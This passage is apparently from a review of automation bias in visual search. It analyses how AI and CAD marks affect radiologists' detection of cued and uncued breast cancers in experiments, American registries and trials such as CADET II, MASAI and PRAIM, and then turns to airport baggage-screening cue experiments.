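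This is direct evidence that professionals can do worse with software than without it. But the experimenters selected cases to reveal the effect, and a detector that marked most cancers could have helped the readers. The experiment also compared separate groups of readers, so chance differences in skill could account for some of the effect.

The later analysis by Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini avoided that problem by comparing each reader with and without software. It found two opposite effects that the average had hidden. Marks raised detection of relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. The best readers were most exposed to this harm because they would otherwise have found some of the cancers that both the software and their colleagues overlooked.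 However, the 14.5-point estimate comes from only six readers and has a wide interval, roughly 3 to 26 points.

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a much larger gap. Eight British readers used second-look review on about 10,000 old screening mammograms, 315 of them from women who had cancer or later developed it. Readers called back 82% of these women when the software had marked the right place and 15% when it had not.

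Differences between the cancers probably explain most of that gap. The software correctly marked 94% of the cancers that the original radiologists found in 1996, but only 17% of those diagnosed later. Many of the later cancers would have been faint or invisible to both people and software in 1996. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* describes a similar difficulty with newer software. On average, reviewers rated the cancers that AI missed as less suspicious than those that human readers missed. Without a record of how the same eight readers did unaided, we can't tell how much the marks added to the gap.

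The figure of 15% also mixes wrong and missing marks. The article describes the 193 women in that group as having a mark in the wrong place, but its table shows that 108 of them had no mark. The callback rate was about 25% for women with only wrong marks (21 of 85) and 7% for women with no marks (8 of 108). This difference could arise even if missing marks are no more harmful than wrong ones, because a reader who calls a woman back for a wrongly marked spot also gets credit for finding her cancer, and an image on which the software found nothing probably had less to see.

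The 29 callbacks without a correct mark are evidence only that the absence of a mark did not always mislead readers, although Gilbert and colleagues take them as evidence that it did not mislead readers. The readers had also trained with the software for two months, on sets in which cancer became progressively rarer, to learn to dismiss false marks.

Radiologists can also give marks too little weight. Nishikawa and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically Missed Cancer*, had eight radiologists read mammograms that included cancers missed in ordinary practice. On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the software's correct marks. They lost much of the software's potential benefit because a mark on a faint cancer looks much like the many false marks around it. A program with the same recall but fewer false alarms might therefore have helped them more, and it might also have given them more reason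 to trust unmarked areas.

### Radiologists and modern AI

Newer AI systems place fewer false marks and usually give each mark a score. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system, which marked regions it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

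Forty of the 60 cases had cancer, and the AI correctly marked 26 of those 40, a recall of 65%. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is one of the clearest measurements of how much cueing reduces professionals' detection of uncued targets, because the same people judged the same cancers both times.

The total number of cancers detected depends on how the readers did with the 26 marked ones. If the medians are treated as averages, the fall means that each reader missed about 4.5 more of the 14 uncued cancers. To make up for this, a reader's detection rate on the marked cancers would have had to rise by about 17 percentage points.

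The readers also made fewer false alarms with AI. Of 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, they cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly reported something on it without AI, and two did with AI. Low scores may have reassured the readers, even though they came with marks.

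Fewer detections and fewer false alarms together suggest that readers raised their threshold for reporting. Their eye movements changed little by comparison. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers paused on a spot 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a drop of about 6%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. Reduced effort may have contributed, but a 6% drop in pauses seems too small to explain so large a fall in detection by itself.

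Every reader worked without AI first, so something other than the marks could have made them more cautious in the second round. The readers also had little experience with AI. The passage Hall quotes describes the AI as failing "to highlight the correct area", which covers both wrong and missing marks.

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues reported a more favorable result in 2025 in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. On average, they detected 87.2% of the cancers with AI and 81.7% without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. But a broader measure of how well their ratings separated cancers from normal images improved clearly, from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

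With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, compared with 11.1% without AI) and looked longer at the cancers (5.4 seconds, compared with 4.4). Reading time hardly changed. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) quotes Gommers as saying that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through normal cases. A low score would presumably also reassure them when a cancer is present.

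The two experiments can both be right, because Gommers and colleagues measured detection of all cancers, while Taib and colleagues looked separately at those the AI missed. Suppose an AI system marks 90% of cancers, raising readers' detection of those by 10 percentage points and lowering their detection of the rest by 32. Detection of all cancers would still rise by about 6 percentage points. An experiment that reported only the total would show an improvement, even though women with uncued cancers would be worse off.

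Marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small trial with chest X-rays, radiologists who saw boxes from the start spent longer on each image and looked at more of the lungs, although they also reached the abnormality sooner.

### Experience and disagreement with the software

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from AI. After ten training cases with correct ratings, the supposed AI was wrong on 12 of the next 40.

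When the AI rating was correct, all groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 45%. Some of this drop could reflect harder cases, because the participants never rated the same cases without AI. Each rating applied to a whole mammogram, so the experiment tested whether radiologists accept a wrong opinion, not whether they overlook a spot outside a box.

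Brain scans show a similar pattern for false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged scans on which AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The most experienced readers did so for 63% with or without AI. Experts may find it easier to resist a false mark than to notice a missing one, because a false mark directs them to the evidence against it. The experienced readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues also handled false marks well but missed many more uncued cancers.

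Readers sometimes overrule software that has missed something. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 76 occasions on which at least five of seven radiologists were right and the AI was wrong, including 52 on which the AI had missed a fracture. This count excludes fractures that both the AI and most of the radiologists missed, so it doesn't show how often readers fail to correct the software.

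Readers may even be more skeptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion after either an AI system or another person had read the mammogram. The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI. But the AI made more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower with AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%). That experiment tested whole opinions too, so it doesn't show how carefully the second readers searched outside any marks.

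### How inflated prevalence limits the results

In several of the experiments with professionals, including those by Alberdi and colleagues, Taib and colleagues and Gommers and colleagues, half or more of the cases contained cancer. The share was lower in other sets, down to about 3% in the set Gilbert and colleagues used, counting women who developed cancer later. In screening, it is below 1%. Comparing readers with and without marks on the same set still shows whether marks can cause misses, because prevalence is the same in both conditions, but it doesn't show how many misses they would cause in a clinic.

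Prevalence affects how often a mark is correct, even if the software stays the same. In Experiment 2 by Kunar and colleagues, 58% of the boxes surrounded a cancer when half the images contained one, but only about 5% did when 2% of the images contained one. The chance that an image without a box contained a cancer also fell, from about 21% to 0.5%. People searching for rare targets therefore have less reason to believe a mark and far more reason to relax when there is none.

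Leaving the known cancer unmarked raised its miss rate by 1 percentage point at high prevalence and by more than 15 points at low prevalence. Drew and colleagues also found that missing marks did more harm when targets were rare. For cancers among several masses, though, missing marks raised the miss rate only at high prevalence. The usual assumption that laboratory tests understate the harm is therefore plausible for easily recognized targets but uncertain for ambiguous ones.

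Selecting cases on which the software failed distorts experiments in another way. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases that Taib and colleagues used, and a reader who noticed this would have had reason to trust it less. In everyday screening, a reader might go weeks without discovering an error and could come to rely on the AI more. But Kunar and colleagues note that mistakes in the clinic have real consequences, which may make readers there more careful than participants in a laboratory.

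Software that removes the least suspicious images would do little to bring screening closer to laboratory conditions. In an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes, Jeremy Wolfe calculates that if 0.4% of women screened have cancer, removing half the cases would raise prevalence among the rest only to 0.8%. Wolfe adds that readers might treat the remaining cases as much more likely to contain cancer than they are. If so, they might search those images more thoroughly and miss fewer cancers than the true prevalence would suggest.

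## Results from breast screening programmes and trials

Experiments with selected cases can show that marks cause misses, but not how often this happens in everyday screening. Screening programmes can measure this only indirectly, because they do no further tests on the women they clear, so nobody knows at the time which of them have a cancer that the readers overlooked.

### Counting what a programme missed

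An interval cancer is a breast cancer that appears between screening rounds, after an examination that found nothing. Some women later notice a lump or another symptom. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes the rate of these cancers as a key indicator of a programme's quality. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and more women die of them.

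The number of interval cancers is an inaccurate measure of how many cancers readers miss, with errors in both directions. Some interval cancers had not yet formed at the time of screening, or dense tissue hid them, so no reader could have found them. Readers also overlook some cancers that grow so slowly that the next screening round detects them, and they are therefore not counted as interval cancers.

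The interval cancer rate is still the best available measure of what radiologists miss. It counts cancers that come to light after a clear screen and before the next one is due. The usual alternative is the detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. Software can raise the detection rate by helping radiologists find slow-growing cancers, some of which would never have caused harm, even if they miss as many dangerous cancers as before. If two similar groups of women are screened, one with software and one without, about as many new cancers should arise in each group afterwards, so a clear difference in interval cancers mostly reflects what the radiologists missed.

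Screening researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. This measure corresponds to reviewer recall.

### Older software in American clinics

American clinics adopted CAD before anyone knew how it affected these figures. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying more for mammograms read with it. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

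A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published an early large evaluation of CAD in 2007. The team found that CAD made readings less accurate by adding false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). The team had records of 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that period, the share of their mammograms leading to a callback rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies became about 20% more common.

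Sensitivity at those seven facilities rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Radiologists missed about 1.0 cancer per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 0.8 after. The study therefore showed no increase in misses with CAD, but it could have failed to detect a modest one, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, and radiologists missed about 25 of those cancers. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, summarized in NEJM Clinician, also found no change in sensitivity, and a much smaller rise in callbacks, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

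Lehman and colleagues examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when more radiologists had become used to the software. They compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, and used cancer registries to identify cancers diagnosed within the following year. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and the interval cancer rate was 0.76 per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.62 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

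The result was worse for CAD when the comparison was limited to the 107 of the 271 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for the women's characteristics, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

### Why the fall does not prove neglect

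Neglect of uncued cancers could have produced the whole fall of 6.3 percentage points among Lehman's radiologists. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), a study of 21,349 examinations, CAD correctly marked 76% of 113 cancers. If it marked the same share for Lehman's radiologists, and they found marked cancers as often as they would have without software, the share of unmarked cancers they found would have dropped by about 26 points. That is close to the 32-point drop that Taib and colleagues measured among British readers using modern AI.

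These figures have several other possible explanations. The radiologists read different women's mammograms with and without CAD, often at different sites, and they may have used CAD more for difficult cases. In this comparison, Lehman and colleagues could adjust for age, race and time since the last mammogram, but not for everything that makes a cancer hard to see. The estimate also rests on few cases. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, those would have included about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed roughly two dozen. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

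Even if CAD did cause the fall, the software may have marked the cancers that radiologists missed. Radiologists who see several false marks on every examination may tire or learn to dismiss marks, and then overlook correctly marked cancers. If they instead neglected unmarked areas, the additional misses would be mainly among unmarked cancers. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to know which cancers the software marked, but registries usually record whether a radiologist used CAD and not where it put its marks.

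Lehman and colleagues mention neglect as a concern, citing an experiment by Taplin and colleagues. In that experiment, CAD raised sensitivity for the masses it marked and lowered it for those it did not, with almost no change overall, according to Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*.

Some early studies were more favorable to CAD because of how they measured its effect. In *Screening mammograms*, for example, radiologists recorded a decision on the plain image and then looked at the marks, which led them to eight cancers beyond the 105 they had already found. This design counts what the marks add after the first search. If radiologists search less carefully because they know that marks are coming, they find fewer cancers on that first search, and the software looks more useful. A radiologist working without the software might have found some of the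 eight.

### One reader with software or two without

British programmes normally have two people read each mammogram, so the CADET II trial, led by Fiona Gilbert, tested whether CAD could replace one of the two readers. The trial's main paper is *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). It included 31,057 women at three English centres, and nearly all of them had their mammograms read once by two readers and once by a single reader with CAD.

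Two readers and a single reader with CAD performed almost equally. Of the 227 cancers that screening found in this group, the two readers caught 199 and the single reader caught 198. The single reader called back more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

A follow-up analysis, *Mammographic Features of Breast Cancers at Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection* (2010), found that both methods led to callbacks for 170 of the same cancers. That leaves 29 that only the pair of readers caught and 28 that only the single reader with CAD caught.

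The follow-up also showed that CAD correctly marked all the cancers that appeared as specks of calcium, 87% of masses and 80% of asymmetric densities, but only 50% of parenchymal deformities, which are distortions in the pattern of the breast tissue. Weighting these rates by how common each type was gives a recall of about 88% for cancers found at screening. The two readers caught more of the deformities than the single reader with CAD did. This is consistent with neglect of uncued cancers, since CAD marked deformities least often.

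But single readers also ignored four of the seven deformities that CAD had correctly marked, compared with six of 117 masses, according to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored*. Deformities seem to have been hard for one person to judge with or without a mark, which is probably why a second reader helped. They made up only 6% of the cancers, too few to separate the two explanations.

CADET II had no group of single readers working without CAD, so it did not measure CAD's effect on a single reader. According to the trial's report, a second reader increases cancer detection by 4% to 14%. As a rough estimate based on that range, one unaided reader would have caught about 175 to 191 of the cancers, and CAD was a net help to the single reader, whatever its effect on detection of unmarked cancers.

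Interval cancers could not have settled the question either, because the design was paired. If either method caught a woman's cancer, she went on to further tests, so only cancers that both methods missed could appear later. To compare interval cancers, researchers need a separate group of women for each method.

### What changed with modern AI

Lehman and colleagues estimate that, at best, older CAD would help detect one additional cancer per 1,000 women, while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. That is two to four per woman, or about 0.5 to 1 per image, since a screening examination normally has four images.

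Modern systems can be far more selective. In the German PRAIM study, which involved 119 radiologists, the software raised an alert only when a radiologist had judged an examination normal and the AI had rated it highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists saw such an alert in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, or 0.9%, and that the alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. For each additional cancer, radiologists had to consider about ten alerts that did not lead to a diagnosis, rather than thousands of marks.

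*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version was better at recognizing cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but not the interval cancers, which they had missed. It gave the highest suspicion score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one.

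Even the oldest software did not do obviously worse on that group. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, CAD marked 16 of 31 interval cancers on the mammograms taken before diagnosis. But the set was small, and CAD placed an average of 2.8 marks per case, so some may have landed on a cancer by chance. A high score for a whole examination also does not show that the software located the cancer. Still, the two figures suggest that modern AI differs from CAD more in raising fewer false alarms than in detecting more overlooked cancers.

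Radiologists who see fewer false alarms may trust unmarked images more, so their detection of uncued cancers could fall more than it did with CAD, even as overall results improve.

Programmes have also changed what they use the software for. CAD marked spots on an image that a radiologist was reading anyway. Newer systems also score the whole examination, and the score can determine whether anyone reads it, how many people do, and how quickly. Other programmes use AI only as a check after people have finished reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes one such check, in the British GEMINI study. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If they cleared a woman whose mammogram the AI had flagged for recall, senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked.

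### A randomized trial with interval cancers

The strongest evidence on modern AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*.

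AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancer, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

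| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that replacing many second readings with this system did not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, the limit the investigators had set in advance, but it did not show that AI reduces them.

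The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply that radiologists using AI found about 74 more cancers, while only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. Most of the additional cancers would probably have caused no symptoms until at least the next screening round. Finding them early may well help the women, but few would have shown up as missed cancers within two years under the standard programme.

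A lower total of interval cancers could also hide more missed uncued cancers. The Norwegian figures for the older version of the software, which is the one MASAI used, imply that about 34 of the 265 cancers found at screening in the Swedish control group, and about 51 of the 93 interval cancers, would have scored below 10. In a hypothetical case, radiologists using AI overlook half of those 34, and all 17 later appear as interval cancers. If the AI also leads them to 28 of the 42 high-scoring cancers that standard reading missed, the total still falls from 93 to 82, about what the trial found, even though women with low-scoring cancers are worse off.

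The trial's results do not indicate that this happened, but the totals cannot rule it out. Even if low-scoring cancers did fare worse, the marks might not be the reason, because those examinations also no longer had a second reader. If the investigators also ran the AI on the control group's mammograms, they could compare low-scoring cancers in both groups, a comparison the American registries could not make.

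### Examinations that the AI labelled normal

PRAIM shows more directly how radiologists treat an image when software finds nothing in it. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. The AI labelled 57% of examinations "normal", and radiologists who used the AI viewer saw that label in their worklist before they opened the images. For suspicious examinations, the alert came only after the radiologist had made a first decision. The "normal" label could therefore influence the radiologist's first search, although the AI's marks could not.

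Radiologists read examinations labelled normal faster, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a label nor an alert. They could also open a list of only the labelled examinations and read them one after another. Some of the time saved would be reasonable without any label, because an image with nothing suspicious takes less time to judge. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, so they cannot say how much of the time saved was due to the label.

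The study's counts allow a rough comparison of results. The AI assessed every examination, including those in the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI viewer. The rates below are per 10,000 examinations that the AI labelled normal.

| Per 10,000 examinations labelled normal | AI viewer used by at least one reader | AI viewer used by neither |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 519 | 509 |
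| Woman called back | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsy | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancer found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations when at least one of them had used the AI viewer and 25 in 107,164 when none had, so the detection rate with the viewer was a little more than half the rate without it. If the rates had been equal, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group, so the label might have prevented up to 16 detections.

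The rest of the table does not fit that explanation well. If readers had trusted the label and skimmed, they should also have called fewer women back, but they called back slightly more. Chance could account for much of the gap, since it rests on 45 cancers. The way radiologists chose their viewer could also account for much of it. Many used the AI viewer for examinations labelled normal and their usual software for the rest, and they may also have switched to their usual software when an examination labelled normal looked doubtful. Eisemann and colleagues corrected statistically for such choices in their main results, but the table gives raw counts. For most women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the other could still catch what the first had missed by skimming.

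Even if the label caused all 16 missed detections, they are few compared with the 204 cancers found after an alert. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed those 204. That may overstate the gain, because people who expect a second check may search less carefully the first time, as the volunteers tested by Du-Crow and colleagues did. The main comparison does not depend on that assumption, and it also favors AI. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with almost the same callback rate.

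PRAIM's 2025 results do not include interval cancers, so they do not show how many women whose examinations the AI labelled normal had a cancer that the radiologists also missed. They also do not show how many women had a cancer that was missed when radiologists rejected the AI's alert, as they did with slightly more than half of the alerts they saw.

### When nobody reads the low-risk examinations

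At the average of 39 seconds per examination, one radiologist would have to read the labelled examinations for about 84 hours to find one of the 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations and the programme had called none of the women back, the advantage in detection over standard reading would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Callbacks would have been 15% lower than under standard reading.

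That calculation removes the 20 cancers that people found with the label in view. Careful readers with no label might have found more, and those extra cancers would also count as losses. At the control group's rate, the loss would be about 36 cancers, still only about 2% of the 1,679 found in the AI group.

A Spanish trial has since tested the method on 31,301 women. According to the French national cancer institute (Institut national du cancer), every examination between March 2022 and January 2024 went through standard double reading and, in parallel, a partly automated strategy. The latter classed low-risk examinations as normal without human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This cut the reading workload by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it also raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers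 per 1,000 women.

However, the automated strategy called back more women (5.5% compared with 4.8%). The gain in detection came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, detection and callbacks stayed about the same.

Human readers still read low-risk women's examinations in this trial because standard double reading continued in parallel. This protected the women and allowed a fair comparison of the two strategies on cancers that at least one of them found. But it also meant that, as in CADET II, interval cancers cannot show which strategy missed more. A programme that stopped reading low-risk examinations would lose the human check that revealed the 20 cancers in PRAIM, and would learn of its detector's misses only when women returned with symptoms. To detect those misses sooner, it would have to keep reading a sample of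 the low-risk examinations.

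## Experiments with baggage X-rays and terrain scenes

Mammography software marks the same disease that the radiologist is looking for. At an airport checkpoint, a screener has to find guns, knives and bombs, but the software may detect only explosives. Baggage experiments can therefore test whether marks for one kind of target change how well people find another kind, which the breast screening studies could not. This matters to rescue teams because their software searches for people, but a dropped glove or rucksack can also show where someone went.

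### What airport software marks

Explosives detection systems recognize objects by their material. According to CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), newer products, called automated prohibited item detection systems, also use shape, so they can pick out a knife or a gun. Both kinds of system can highlight the suspicious part of the image. Researchers call this highlighting a direct cue. An indirect cue, such as a colored border around the whole image, shows that a bag contains something suspicious but not where it is.

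*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that modern systems for detecting explosives in cabin bags catch 75% to 90% of them and raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags. Almost no passenger carries a bomb, so nearly every mark a screener sees on a real bag is false. Even counting the fictional threats that airports insert, only about 2% to 4% of images contain a prohibited item.

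Systems that highlight knives and guns are now reaching checkpoints. Frankfurt Airport was installing one in January 2026 (Bielby, 2026, *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*). CASRA has announced an eye-tracking experiment to test how much detection improves when such a system highlights a threat correctly, whether detection suffers when the system misses one, and whether screeners concentrate less than they do without it. The announcement came before the analysis and gives no results. Two Swiss experiments with professional screeners do report results, but they used simulated explosives-detection software.

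### Bombs the software missed

In the 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues analyzed the decisions of 98 screeners from one international airport. Every prohibited item was inside an electronic device, either a laptop or an everyday object such as a kettle or speakerphone. One group saw the devices in trays without the software, a second saw them in trays with the software's marks, and a third saw them inside packed bags with the marks.

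Each screener judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife. The software marked 12 of the 16 bombs and placed false marks on 34 harmless images. The table shows how often screeners reported a threat.

| Share of images that screeners reported | Devices in trays, with marks | Devices inside bags, with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, marked | 58% | 46% |
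| Bomb, unmarked | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless, marked | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless, unmarked | 9% | 3% |

Screeners therefore missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those inside bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that the screeners relied too much on the software. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish this because nobody searched the packed bags without the software, so there is no baseline for the 82%.

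The tray experiment did include an unaided group, but the article doesn't give that group's separate rate for the four bombs that the software left unmarked. Screeners with marks found just over half of all the bombs in trays, significantly more than the unaided group, so unaided screeners must have missed about half or more. A 60% miss rate for the unmarked bombs is not far above that, and with only four such bombs per screener, one or two unusually well-hidden ones could account for the difference.

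The screeners also dismissed 42% of the correct marks on bombs in trays and 54% of those on bombs in bags, so they did not trust the software completely. It seems more likely that they had trouble recognizing a bomb inside a device, whether or not it had a frame around it. Since most marks were false, they also had reason to doubt a mark they could not confirm by eye.

Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners stop deciding whether the software's marks are correct and send every marked bag to a second search, where staff test for traces of explosives or open the bag. The figures support this recommendation. Screeners with the software found about 39% of the bombs, although the software had marked 75%. If every marked bag had gone to a search that always found the bomb, and screeners had still found 18% of the unmarked bombs, they would together have found about 80%. Staff would have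 had to search about 12% of the bags.

Most of that gain would come from bombs that the software had already marked. Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners keep inspecting every image, because explosives detection systems miss some bombs that only a visual search can find.

The software had no effect on how well screeners found guns and knives. None of the images with a gun or knife had a mark, so the experiment tested how screeners respond to unmarked images when the software is built to detect something else. Screeners knew that the software detected explosives, and they apparently did not take the lack of a mark as evidence that a bag held no knife.

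### Knives beside a false mark

A false explosives mark in a bag with a knife was more harmful. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, recruited 112 screeners and analyzed the results of 99. Each judged 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. For every screener, the software marked 48 of the 64 bombs and made 32 false marks. The three groups differed only in where the false marks appeared.

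| Group | False marks on harmless bags | False marks on bags with a gun | False marks on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong marks only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners in both groups with wrong marks missed more knives than those in the group with false alarms only, by about 8 percentage points. For guns, which are larger than knives and vary less in shape, only the group with both kinds of error did significantly worse.

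An average over all 32 knives understates the effect on the knives that shared a bag with a false mark. In the group with false marks only, half of the knife images had a false mark. If the marks did not affect detection in the other half, it must have fallen by about 16 points in the bags with false marks. In the group with both kinds of error, only a quarter of the knife images had a false mark, yet the gap was about as large.

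Huegli and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the group with wrong marks only, every bag with a red frame contained something prohibited, either a bomb in the frame or a weapon elsewhere. Screeners could therefore learn to keep looking when the framed object was harmless. When some frames also appeared on harmless bags, a harmless object in a frame was a less reliable sign of a weapon elsewhere. Checkpoint marks are even less informative, because almost all of them are on harmless bags.

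Unlike the volunteers tested by Kunar and colleagues, these screeners had to click on the object before reporting a threat. They got no credit if they missed the knife and reported the harmless object in the frame, so the measured loss means that they found fewer knives.

The screeners recognized most of the wrong marks as wrong and rated their trust in the software at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so belief in the marks does not explain the missed knives either. The groups did not differ in how long they took to answer. The screeners may have spent part of their usual time on the framed object, leaving less for the rest of the bag. Huegli and colleagues propose that wrong marks cause people to stop searching, but they had no eye tracking to show where screeners looked.

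The experiment had no group working without the software, so it shows the harm of a misplaced mark compared with no mark on the same bag, not the net effect of having the system. That effect is probably small for knives at an airport. If the software falsely marks 7% of bags, as it did in the experiment, and knives are no more likely than other objects to share a bag with a false mark, a 16-point loss on those bags would mean missing about one more knife in every hundred. This estimate could be too low, because prohibited items appeared in 24% of the images, far more than at a checkpoint, and Huegli and colleagues expect wrong marks to do more damage when targets are rare. The mammogram experiments by Kunar and colleagues support that expectation only unevenly.

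The bombs in this experiment help explain the 2022 result. Here, too, the software marked 75% of them, but screeners found 90% to 93% of all bombs. Even if they found every marked bomb, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. These bombs were not inside electronics, and trained screeners know what the wires, detonator and power source look like. Results for uncued targets differed greatly even though detector recall was the same, which suggests that how recognizable a target is matters at least as much as how far people trust the software.

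As in 2022, the recommendation is that every marked bag should go to a second search and that screeners should still inspect the image for guns, knives and bombs. If a mark leads automatically to a search, the screener no longer has to work out what is in the frame, and staff who open the bag may also find the knife.

### A circle on the object or a border around the bag

An indirect cue does not mark a location, so it cannot draw attention to the wrong corner of a bag, but the person still has to search the whole image. Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, compared direct and indirect cues by giving some participants a green circle around a possible target and others a green border around the whole image. Each kind of cue had a more reliable and a less reliable version.

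People relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border. A more reliable circle also improved their performance, but a more reliable border made little difference. This makes sense if people often fail to find the object even after a correct warning. Goh's eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants with circles spent longer looking at the target.

In a second session, everyone searched without cues. Those who had used cues before did better than a control group that never had, and the advantage was largest among those who had used the more reliable circle. Goh attributes this partly to the time participants had spent inspecting the targets. Direct cues may teach people what targets look like, at least over two sessions. The result provides little evidence about whether years of relying on marks would weaken a screener's own search.

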